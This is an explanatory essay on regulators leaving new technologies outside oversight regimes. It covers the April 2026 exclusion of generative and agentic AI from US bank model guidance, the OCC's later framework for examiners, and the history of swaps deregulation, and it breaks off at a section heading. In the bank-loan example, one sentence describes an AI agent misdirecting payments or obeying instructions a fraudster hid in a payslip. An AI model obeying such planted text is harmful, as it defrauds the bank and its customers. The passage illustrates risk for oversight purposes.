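# Leaving the newest technology outside existing oversight: the record of past exclusions and what it means for frontier AI

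## What it means to leave a new technology outside an oversight regime

An oversight regime is a body of law or guidance under which an authority can see, question or restrict an activity. Examples include banking supervision, the licensing of medicines and the rules for commodity exchanges. When a technology appears that a regime might cover, legislators or regulators have to decide whether it does. Sometimes they make an exclusion, which is a decision that the regime does not apply, or does not yet apply, to an instrument or system. They often do so because nobody understands the technology well enough to write sensible rules for it. American authorities have made exclusions for financial contracts, laboratory tests and private spacecraft. In April 2026 three US banking agencies made one for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) and agentic AI (AI that takes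 actions through software tools toward a goal, with limited human direction).

An exclusion deliberately limits agencies' jurisdiction over a technology. This differs from having no dedicated law, since a technology without its own statute can still fall under general law and agencies with broad mandates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and adds that such agencies can fill gaps only within their legal jurisdiction.

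An oversight regime gives an authority information by requiring firms to register, file reports or keep records. It also lets officials question firms, so an examiner can ask a bank why a model turned down a loan and expect an answer. Finally, it lets the authority restrict what firms do, through measures ranging from licence conditions to an outright ban. An exclusion can remove one of these powers and leave the others. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 left the US Securities and Exchange Commission able to pursue fraud in some swaps (private contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a rate, price or event) but barred it from requiring routine reports about them. Under a 2004 US law on private spaceflight, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches, but for a set period it could not write most safety rules for the people on board.

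The April 2026 banking guidance left out generative and agentic AI, but bank regulators kept the right to question banks about them. By June they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters story relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for such questions, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI.

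Information is probably the worst of these to lose, because an authority that receives no reports on an activity will not know when to restrict it, even if it has the power to do so. An authority that receives reports but cannot restrict the activity can still take evidence to the legislature.

### The legal forms and who can undo them

Exclusions take at least six legal forms. Re-entry, the return of an excluded activity to an oversight regime, needs a different act in each.

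| Form | Example | Who can reverse it, and by what act |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exclusion: a law places the activity outside a regime | The Commodity Futures Modernization Act took most privately negotiated swaps out of futures law | The legislature, by a new statute |
| Agency exemption: an agency grants relief and keeps its authority | The US futures regulator exempted certain swaps in 1993 | The agency, by a new rule or order; the legislature can also step in |
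| Enforcement discretion: an agency chooses not to apply rules it says it has the power to apply | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades did not apply most device rules to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself | The agency, by announcing that it will enforce, subject to challenge in court |
| Moratorium: a law forbids an authority to make rules for a set period | The 2004 spaceflight law | Nobody needs to act, since it lapses on its date; the legislature can extend it or end it early |
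| Scope note: guidance states what it does not cover | The April 2026 bank guidance put generative and agentic AI out of scope in a footnote | The agencies that wrote it, by a new letter or bulletin |
| A definition that happens not to fit | EU medical device law turns on the purpose a maker intends, and the maker of a general chatbot may declare no medical one | The legislature, by amending the text; an agency or court, by reading it more broadly |

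The last form of exclusion requires no decision. The drafters of a definition may have had no view on a product that did not exist when they wrote it, but the effect can be the same as if they had left it out deliberately.

On paper, the scope note is the easiest exclusion to reverse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is a letter that replaced two older letters, and another letter could replace it. But one of those older letters dated from 2011, so a change that required only a few officials and no vote still took fifteen years. Enforcement discretion can also look easier to reverse than it is. The agency can in principle start enforcing at any time, but by the time it does, firms have built businesses on its restraint and have every reason to argue in court that it never had the power.

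A moratorium differs from other exclusions because it has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature does nothing, the agency regains the power to make rules, though it must still write them. A statutory exclusion without a sunset clause stays in force until the legislature changes it.

### The promise to wait until the technology is understood

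Authorities that exclude something new tend to present the exclusion as temporary. The reason given in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, was that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty wears off, so a reason of this kind implies a promise to come back to the matter once somebody understands it. Taken apart, the promise makes three claims about the future:

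1. Someone will study the activity.
2. The study will finish.
3. The legislature or agency will then extend its authority to the activity.

The bulletin addressed the first claim with a plan to ask the public for information "in the near future". It gave no date for reaching a conclusion and did not commit to any particular action afterward.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. A technology is hardest to study where its exclusion has cut off the reports that researchers would use, so waiting to learn more also slows the research. The second claim is weak for any technology that keeps changing, because some part of it will always be new. AI could remain "rapidly evolving" for decades. Novelty also does not imply that an authority should hold back. In its November framework, the OCC (2026) again described the technology as novel and fast-changing, but this time it concluded that it should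 issue a document for examiners and revise it regularly.

Some evidence on the third claim comes from agencies that began with a light touch. The legal scholar Tim Wu had recommended that agencies respond to disruptive products with "threats", his term for guidance documents and warning letters, rather than binding rules, because threats are flexible and easy to correct. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) tested this advice against the experience of two agencies. The FDA took roughly this approach to computerised medical devices in the late 1980s, and its statements became outdated as computing changed. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications, began the same way with the Internet but later turned its threats into binding rules and enforced them. Cortez concluded that a tentative first posture "can calcify", and that it usually takes a tragedy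 or other massive failure to reopen the question.

Two agencies are a small sample, and their records conflict, but both had jurisdiction over the product throughout. If inertia can set in even then, there is little reason to expect it to be weaker where a statute has removed that jurisdiction.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for waiting and the best-known argument against it both go back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

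*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see those effects, but change is hard. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects the prediction horn, and the difficulty of changing it later the control horn.

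Technologies get harder to control because they become entrenched. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling identify further obstacles in Collingridge's work. Competition can lead everyone to focus only on improving the current design, experts committed to a technology deflect criticism of it, and large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times are slow and expensive to change.

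The dilemma does not settle whether to regulate early, because its first half supports waiting and its second supports acting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. That rules can become entrenched, as technologies can, is a fair argument for patience.

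Collingridge's answer was to give up on forecasting and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers on responsible innovation tend to overlook his other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Corrigibility applies rather well to exclusions, because leaving a technology out of a regime is a decision made in ignorance. A statute that ends reporting and has no end date makes a mistaken exclusion slow to discover and hard to undo. A scope note does better, provided examiners keep asking questions.

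Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires a forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy's answer is that with most technologies, people are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. They could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and it weakens any argument for exclusion that rests on novelty alone, because an authority that cannot predict everything about a product may still know enough to ask for reports on it.

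The historical record also counts against the strict version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control often did catch up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. The article credits part of this success to familiar mechanisms of harm, since regulators already know how to measure exhaust emissions even when the machine is new. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, and the article credits success there to redundant safety systems and a limited number of technically competent operators. The hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is new, where harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI, which people can put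 to many uses its developer did not specify, looks closer to these cases than to car emissions. The article also counts catching up as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

The same article breaks the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Control is supposed to be easy in Collingridge's early stage, but an exclusion removes legal authority at exactly that stage. Regulators then face a legal obstacle as well as whatever entrenchment the technology would have produced anyway.

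### Goodhart's boundary problem

Collingridge's dilemma concerns time and would arise even if no authority had drawn a line between covered and uncovered activity, but drawing that line has effects of its own. During the financial crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective regulation tends to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, so business moves outside it.

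*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report on the lessons of the same crisis, explains the mechanism in an appendix. When rules constrain regulated firms, they lower those firms' return on capital. Customers and funds move to substitutes outside the rules, and regulated firms protect themselves by opening connected operations there. Commercial banks did this before 2007 with conduits and structured investment vehicles, off-balance-sheet entities that held securities. In a crisis, creditors move their money back from unprotected firms to protected ones, which forces the unprotected firms to sell assets at fire-sale prices. The banks also still carried some of the risk they had appeared to move out, and when markets turned, the losses in many of these vehicles came back to them.

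The argument applies only to regulation "that actually bites", in Goodhart's phrase. Firms have little reason to avoid guidance they don't have to follow. The report even suggests that if no one tries to avoid a rule, supervisors should ask whether it has any effect. Escape from regulation is also not always harmful. When foreign banks financed the Canary Wharf office project in London, British regulators were relieved that others bore the risk.

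Firms can still avoid regulation after its boundary is redrawn. If a rule applies above a certain size, activity clusters just below that size. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* therefore recommends that supervisors identify institutions so large or connected that their failure would disrupt a key market, let them choose between shrinking and accepting regulation, and move the boundary as markets change. Outside finance, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) also warns that operators may circumvent rules, and recommends periodic review as the default for emerging technologies.

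Goodhart's argument needs some care when applied to new technology. The boundary he describes mostly separates kinds of institution, whereas an exclusion for a new technology separates kinds of tool, and one firm may use both covered and uncovered tools. A new tool may also spread simply because it is better. Growth outside a regime is therefore weak evidence that firms are avoiding oversight, unless someone can show that they chose the uncovered product because it was uncovered or designed it to stay uncovered.

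Britain's fringe banks are a clearer case, though regulation was only part of the cause there too. In the early 1970s these lenders did much of the country's property finance outside the controls on the main banks. The collapse of the property market in autumn 1973 brought them down, and the Bank of England organised a "Lifeboat" to rescue the sounder ones. The state had found that it could not let them fail, which gave it a strong reason to supervise them. Parliament extended supervision to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979, six years after the crash.

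## Generative and agentic AI outside US bank model guidance

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, value their assets and estimate how much they could lose. Model risk management is how a bank tests, approves and monitors those models. For fifteen years, the main US text on it was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope in a footnote. The effect of that exclusion depends partly on whether the old guidance covered such systems.

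### What the agencies asked of banks in 2011

The agencies said model risk arises when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. To keep track of both dangers, every bank was to maintain a firm-wide inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks.

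The main check was validation. People who had not built the model and had no stake in whether it passed were to examine it before the bank first used it, and the bank was to review every model at least once a year. Validators began with conceptual soundness, asking whether research and industry practice supported the design, whether the data resembled the bank's own customers or markets, and how much the output changed when an input changed slightly.

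For ongoing monitoring, staff were to check while the model was in daily use that the incoming data stayed accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They were also to track how often employees overrode the model, because frequent overrides often mean it needs rebuilding. Outcomes analysis compared the model's forecasts with what actually happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, for example, the bank can wait and count the defaults.

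The principle behind these checks was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with a reason to look for a model's faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed. Control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and the bank was to reject a model with flaws too severe to repair. Similar expectations applied to models from outside suppliers. The bank was to ask the supplier for test results and evidence of how it had developed the model, and to plan for the supplier ending its support.

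In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve extended all this to every bank it supervised, in proportion to each bank's size and complexity.

### Whether a system that writes text was ever a "model"

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be based on judgment, as long as the output was "quantitative in nature". On a plain reading, this definition excludes a chatbot that drafts letters to customers.

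A determined lawyer could still argue that a chatbot is a model under the guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC described models as having a component that translates estimates into useful business information, and a language model works by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text. Probably nobody had this reading in mind in 2011. How a bank uses the system matters more. If a bank has the same language model read customer complaints and score each one from 0 to 100 for legal risk, the output is a number and the definition fits easily. The same system could therefore count as a model in one department but not in another.

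The agencies had added a footnote saying that approaches outside the definition of a model "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". A bank that decided its chatbot was not a model was therefore still expected to have rigorous controls for it.

It is less clear how banks treated such systems. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), published four days before the exclusion, described banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots, which does not suggest a settled practice. The exclusion is indirect evidence that some banks or examiners had been applying the model guidance to generative AI, since the agencies would have had little reason to exclude something everyone already considered outside it. But the agencies may simply have wanted to prevent arguments.

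### The April 2026 text, clause by clause

The new definition of a model is narrower. It begins with the word "complex" and excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, as well as software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the agencies described spreadsheets that employees build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk. The definition of model risk is also narrower. It now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind, and the agencies listed damage to a bank's reputation as one of them.

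The agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Most US banks are far smaller. The guidance is also relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate their models every year.

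The wording of the 2026 guidance is also softer. Under the 2011 guidance, banks "should maintain" a model inventory, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now call an inventory "common industry practice". Reviews were annual, and their frequency now varies with the model. Alongside the new guidance, the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which removed some of the material written for even the most traditional models.

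The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in its third footnote, which is four sentences long. The first two sentences state the exclusion and give novelty as the reason. In the third, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the document does not cover. The last sentence keeps in scope traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a machine-learning model that predicts defaults is still covered, however complicated it is.

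The footnote is attached to the sentence that excludes spreadsheets and fixed-rule software, and its wording on controls applies to everything outside the document. An AI agent that can move money therefore gets the same treatment as a spreadsheet that adds up branch expenses. The biggest practical change for systems that write text may be that the bank now decides which controls are appropriate. The 2011 definition probably never covered most of these systems, but under the old footnote they still needed a rigorous control process.

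The agencies did not define "generative" or "agentic" in the footnote, which leaves some awkward borderline cases. A bank might use a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass the income figure to a statistical model that predicts default. The guidance would cover the statistical model but not the language model. But the agencies list input quality among the factors that make a model risky, so a careful validator would probably want to check the language model too.

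### What an exclusion from voluntary guidance removes

The April 2026 guidance is not binding. The 2011 text was not law either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations" that banks should meet. The agencies now state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. Even if they had kept generative AI in scope, an examiner could not have criticised a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, so on this view the footnote excluding generative AI removed nothing enforceable.

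The agencies may still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. That standard does not depend on the technology. In November the OCC repeated that it expects banks to operate safely and soundly whether their activities are traditional or novel, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

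The protection the backstop gives depends on how readily examiners use it. After a joint final rule with another agency, the OCC rewrote its policies on enforcement and on "matters requiring attention", the findings that examiners tell a bank to correct. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* says the purpose was to focus attention on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. The OCC may still escalate against a large bank over practices it would tolerate at a community bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

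The backstop also applies late, because an examiner can call a practice unsafe only once it exists and is bad enough, while model guidance describes work to do before a bank turns the system on. Control staff can point to that work when a business line wants to launch next week. The work also produces records, so an examiner can check an inventory to see where the bank uses AI, which is faster than interviewing staff. The footnote therefore probably took little legal power from the agencies, but it left banks and examiners without a common list of things to check.

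### The agencies' reasons and the objections to them

The argument from novelty is stronger than it looks in four sentences, because the 2011 checks fit generative AI badly. Developers were to start with a clear statement of a model's purpose, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose. Outcomes analysis compares a forecast with a later event, and most drafted letters have no such event to check against. Validators were to study the design and the underlying data, which the supplier of a language model may keep secret and may change with little notice. A bank that followed the old text exactly might have produced extensive documentation of little use, or kept a helpful tool out of service.

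But the 2011 guidance already contained a procedure for models that a bank lacked the data to validate before use, and the agencies noted that it applied particularly to new models. The bank was to record the lack of data, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. The agencies kept a version of this procedure in April 2026, when they suggested limits on use or closer monitoring for a model that a bank needs before validation is complete. They could have treated generative AI the same way, and they gave no reason in the footnote for not doing so. Some foreign bank supervisors kept generative AI in scope.

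Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has made a different case, based on innovation. She said supervisory guidance "should not be a barrier" to banks that want to try new tools, in a speech quoted in Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In July she argued for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). That principle is sensible, but it supports sorting uses by risk, and excluding generative and agentic AI from the guidance removes the riskiest uses along with the harmless ones. The exclusion also seems inconsistent with the "technology-neutral approach" that the OCC says it takes, since the footnote sorts systems by their technology.

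Critics have mostly complained about uncertainty rather than leniency. In June, Senator Mark Warner urged the Treasury Secretary to convene banks, technology companies and others to clarify how the financial sector should use AI agents. Warner (2026) wrote that a lack of regulatory clarity stifles innovation and puts financial institutions and their customers at risk. If he is right, the exclusion discourages the innovation Bowman wants to encourage, because cautious banks will hold back until they know what examiners will accept. Neither side has produced figures on whether banks adopted AI faster or slower after April.

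The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Hardly any company was using generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of later lawsuits would produce a huge percentage increase, and the figure covers more than banks. The insurance gaps are the stronger point, because a bank that must choose its own controls may also have to bear the full cost of choosing badly.

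Others accept the exclusion but deny that it relieves banks of responsibility. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the agencies as saying that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but adds that banks must still face its risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, went further in September. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that examiners already have tools they can use to make sure these systems operate safely. If he is right, the agencies understood the technology well enough to say something useful about it, even if they could not have written lasting rules.

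### What happened between April and October

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request for information they promised in April. It was the only specific step they had announced toward studying the technology.

Banks did have some federal material. In February the Treasury Department had issued an AI lexicon and an AI risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned resources, as Kuehner-Hebert reported in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026). Less than three weeks after the exclusion, the OCC warned in a report on risks to banks that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). The footnote covers the AI that banks use, so it does not conflict with a warning about the AI that criminals use against them. But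 banks were also using AI to defend themselves, which makes the wait for guidance harder to justify.

Examiners questioned banks about AI without waiting for the request for information. These questions had become part of routine examinations by June, and they grew more pointed. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they deployed AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The account rests on unnamed sources, and asking questions does not set standards, but the regulators were collecting information about the excluded systems.

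State regulators issued written guidance on AI faster than the federal agencies did. They supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not assets. In September their umbrella group published a playbook for inspecting AI, with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The group had no comprehensive federal rule to build on, according to PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026). By mid-November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so the same bank could get written expectations from its state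 examiner and a footnote from its federal one.

In a September letter, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They wanted legislators to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which had placed agentic AI outside their guidance over the year, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

Federal regulators also put forward a proposal on third-party risk that month, which matters here because a bank that rents a language model depends on the supplier for information about it. In the April guidance, the agencies applied their principles to suppliers' products and acknowledged that a bank may never see a supplier's code, data or methods. But the guidance excludes generative AI, so those principles do not cover a supplier's generative model.

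### The OCC's framework of 4 November

The OCC addressed the excluded systems 201 days after the April guidance, in Bulletin 2026-54. The attached framework for examiners covers banks' everyday use of AI in areas such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC explains in a footnote that its April principles still apply to other AI models, so the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones.

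The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026. The term covers everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, including old fraud filters, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for systems far more capable than any human.

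The framework has sixteen components. For instance, before a bank deploys an agent, it may document what the agent is for, what it must not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach and when a human must step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches the system run and has a practical ability to intervene. Other components cover how a bank would suspend a failing agent and carry on without it, and the risk that attackers could use an agent's permissions to gain access. Model risk principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating.

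The framework's most useful idea is that a bank may rank a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The agencies had excluded both in April, the drafting model because it was generative, and the simple agent because it was an agent and also because it followed fixed rules. The April text also ranks models partly by how much depends on them, but only those that its definition and footnote leave in scope.

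The framework sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and said that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Banks will probably study the framework closely anyway. Morrison Foerster recommends it as a guide to what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer who knows the likely questions will want answers ready. The framework thus goes some way toward bringing the excluded systems back under oversight. It organises the OCC's existing power to ask questions about them, but adds no reports that banks must file and no new power to restrict what banks do.

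### A scorecard and an agent in the same bank

A national bank with $60 billion in assets might use two systems to make personal loans. The first is a credit scorecard that gives each applicant points for income, existing debts and repayment record, and the bank lends to people above a cut-off. The second is an AI agent running on a supplier's language model. It reads the application file, writes to applicants about missing documents and releases the money once the applicant's score is above the cut-off.

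| Document | Credit scorecard | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance | A model. The bank should list it, have independent staff validate it, review it at least yearly and compare its predictions with actual defaults | Probably not a model, since it produces letters and actions, not estimates. The bank should still put it under a rigorous control process |
| April 2026 guidance | Still a model. The same kinds of checks are sound practice, at a frequency that suits the model | Out of scope. The bank's own governance should guide its choice of controls |
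| OCC framework, November 2026 | The April principles continue to apply | Examiners may ask about its purpose, permissions, human oversight, testing and supplier, and how the bank would suspend it. The bank has no new standard to meet |

The finished scorecard only adds up points, but it stays in scope because statistics were used to set them. Bankers also know its failures well. If it is too generous, defaults rise over the following months and outcomes analysis detects the trend. The agent, by contrast, could pay a hundred loans into the wrong accounts in an afternoon, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a payslip. Between April and November, the federal model guidance was far more useful for managing the scorecard's slower, more familiar failures than the agent's.

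Oversight also depends on which agency supervises the bank. The OCC wrote its framework for its own examiners, who cover national banks. If the same bank had a state charter, its federal examiners would come from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC and would not use the OCC's framework, though its state examiners could use their own playbook. Any of the three federal agencies could still treat the misdirected payments as an unsafe or unsound practice, but only after the money had left the bank.

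## How swaps were left outside futures and securities law, 1989 to 2000

US banking agencies excluded generative AI from their model guidance with one footnote. The exclusion of swaps from US futures law developed over eleven years and took four legal forms: something close to enforcement discretion in 1989, an agency exemption in 1993, a moratorium in 1998 and a statutory exclusion in 2000.

### A swap, and what happens if it is void

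Suppose a company owes $10 million at a floating interest rate and worries that rates will rise. It signs a five-year swap with a bank. Each year the company pays the bank 6% of $10 million, or $600,000, and the bank pays the company the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate rises to 8%, the company owes its lender $800,000, but the bank pays it $800,000, so its total cost is the $600,000 it pays the bank. If the rate falls to 4%, its total cost is still $600,000, and it would have paid only $400,000 without the swap. The two sides normally settle only the difference, so the bank would pay the company $200,000 a year at 8%, and the company would pay the bank $200,000 a year at 4%. They never exchange the $10 million itself, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate the payments.

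A swap like this is an over-the-counter (OTC) contract, which the two parties agree directly instead of on an exchange. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a futures contract, which commits two parties to a later trade at a price fixed today, had to trade on an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A future traded anywhere else was "illegal and unenforceable", the lawyer Kloner (2001) wrote in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Congress had drafted the law broadly in 1974, before anyone foresaw a swaps market. Jickling (2003) observed in an analysis for Congress, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, that swaps and futures do the same economic job and can sometimes replace each other. A judge could plausibly have ruled that a swap was a future and therefore unenforceable.

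The losing side of a swap would have a strong reason to ask for that ruling. With rates at 8%, the bank in the example owes $200,000 a year, and it could stop paying if a court found the contract void. A currency trader named Tauber, sued over sixty-eight trades, argued that he owed nothing because the trades had taken place off an exchange (Lockwood, *From bombs to boons*, 2020). He lost in 1993, in part because the court considered him a sophisticated trader. Another court had found in 1990 that certain contracts for Brent oil were futures, according to *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, a 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

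A similar ruling on swaps could have voided contracts with notional amounts in the trillions of dollars. This was the strongest argument for an exclusion, and it didn't depend on swaps being safe, because even someone who wanted strict regulation of swaps would have wanted courts to enforce the contracts.

### From a policy statement to an exemption

The CFTC left swaps alone for most of the 1980s. Jickling suggests this was partly because the main dealers were large banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers the CFTC was used to supervising. Bank regulators may have been glad that banks were earning income from swaps after years of bad loans. Securities firms tended to put their swaps business in affiliates over which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had very little authority.

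In July 1989 the CFTC said in a policy statement that most swaps had elements of futures or options but that regulating them as such was not appropriate. It promised to leave a swap alone if the parties had tailored its terms, used no clearing house, entered it as part of their business and did not market it to the public. But Congress had not yet given the CFTC power to exempt a future from the rule that futures be traded on an exchange, so dealers still could not be sure how a judge would treat a swap in a private lawsuit.

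The Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992 gave the CFTC the power it had lacked to exempt a class of contracts, provided that the exemption served the public interest and only "appropriate persons", such as banks and larger companies, took part. Congress let the agency exempt swaps without deciding whether they were futures. But a separate law banned futures on individual stocks, and the CFTC could not grant exemptions from that ban. If a court decided that a swap tied to a company's shares was a future, the ban would apply.

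The CFTC used its new power in January 1993 and backdated the exemption to 1974. A swap qualified if it met four conditions:

- Both parties were eligible, which meant financial institutions, governments, businesses above certain sizes and individuals with more than $10 million in assets.
- The swap was not one of a set of interchangeable contracts with standard economic terms.
- Each party's creditworthiness mattered to the deal, which ruled out a clearing house that would take over the risk of default.
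- The parties did not trade it on a facility where many participants could accept one another's offers.

The CFTC's aim was partly to stop an unregulated exchange from developing under the exemption, as it later explained in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. It did not require swap dealers to register, hold capital, keep records or file reports, but could have added these requirements later by a new rule.

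By 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, judged that for most swaps the CFTC had reduced or eliminated the risk that the contract would be unenforceable. The GAO's *Commodity Exchange Act Issues Remain* still found legal risk for a narrow group, mainly swaps tied to shares. The best argument for a broader exclusion had therefore lost much of its force. It was regaining some because the market was outgrowing the exemption, whose terms would have to be revised. Jickling found that by 2000 the financial swap market as a whole met only the first of the exemption's four conditions. Many contracts had become standard, and firms were proposing or opening swap exchanges and clearing houses.

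### The losses of 1994

Swaps are a type of derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price or rate of something else. In the mid-1990s several large users of derivatives lost large sums. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, had large losses on interest-rate swaps. Orange County, California, lost about $2 billion, by Lockwood's account, and filed for bankruptcy in December 1994. Its treasurer had borrowed heavily and bought swaps that paid only if interest rates fell.

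Regulators mostly blamed the people involved. That was a fair explanation for Orange County, where the treasurer's borrowing would have been dangerous with or without swaps, but it fits less well where the dealer misled the customer. The SEC and the CFTC brought enforcement actions against a Bankers Trust subsidiary for misleading Gibson Greetings, a card company, about the value of its derivatives. The CFTC had kept its power over this kind of fraud in 1993.

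In a 1994 report, the GAO warned that the sudden failure of a large derivatives dealer could cause problems at other firms, including federally insured banks. It found no comprehensive industry or federal requirements to ensure that dealers managed their risks well. It also found that accounting rules had not kept up with the business. The GAO wanted better international coordination but left primary responsibility for managing risk with company boards.

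After that report, Lockwood writes, major legislative proposals largely faded and a voluntary scheme took their place. Six large securities firms agreed on a framework for managing derivatives risk, and most of them began sending the CFTC quarterly reports. These listed each firm's twenty largest exposures by credit rating and industry, without naming the other party. An official could see that a firm had a large exposure to one customer, but not whether the other firms were exposed to the same customer.

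### Brooksley Born's seventy-five questions

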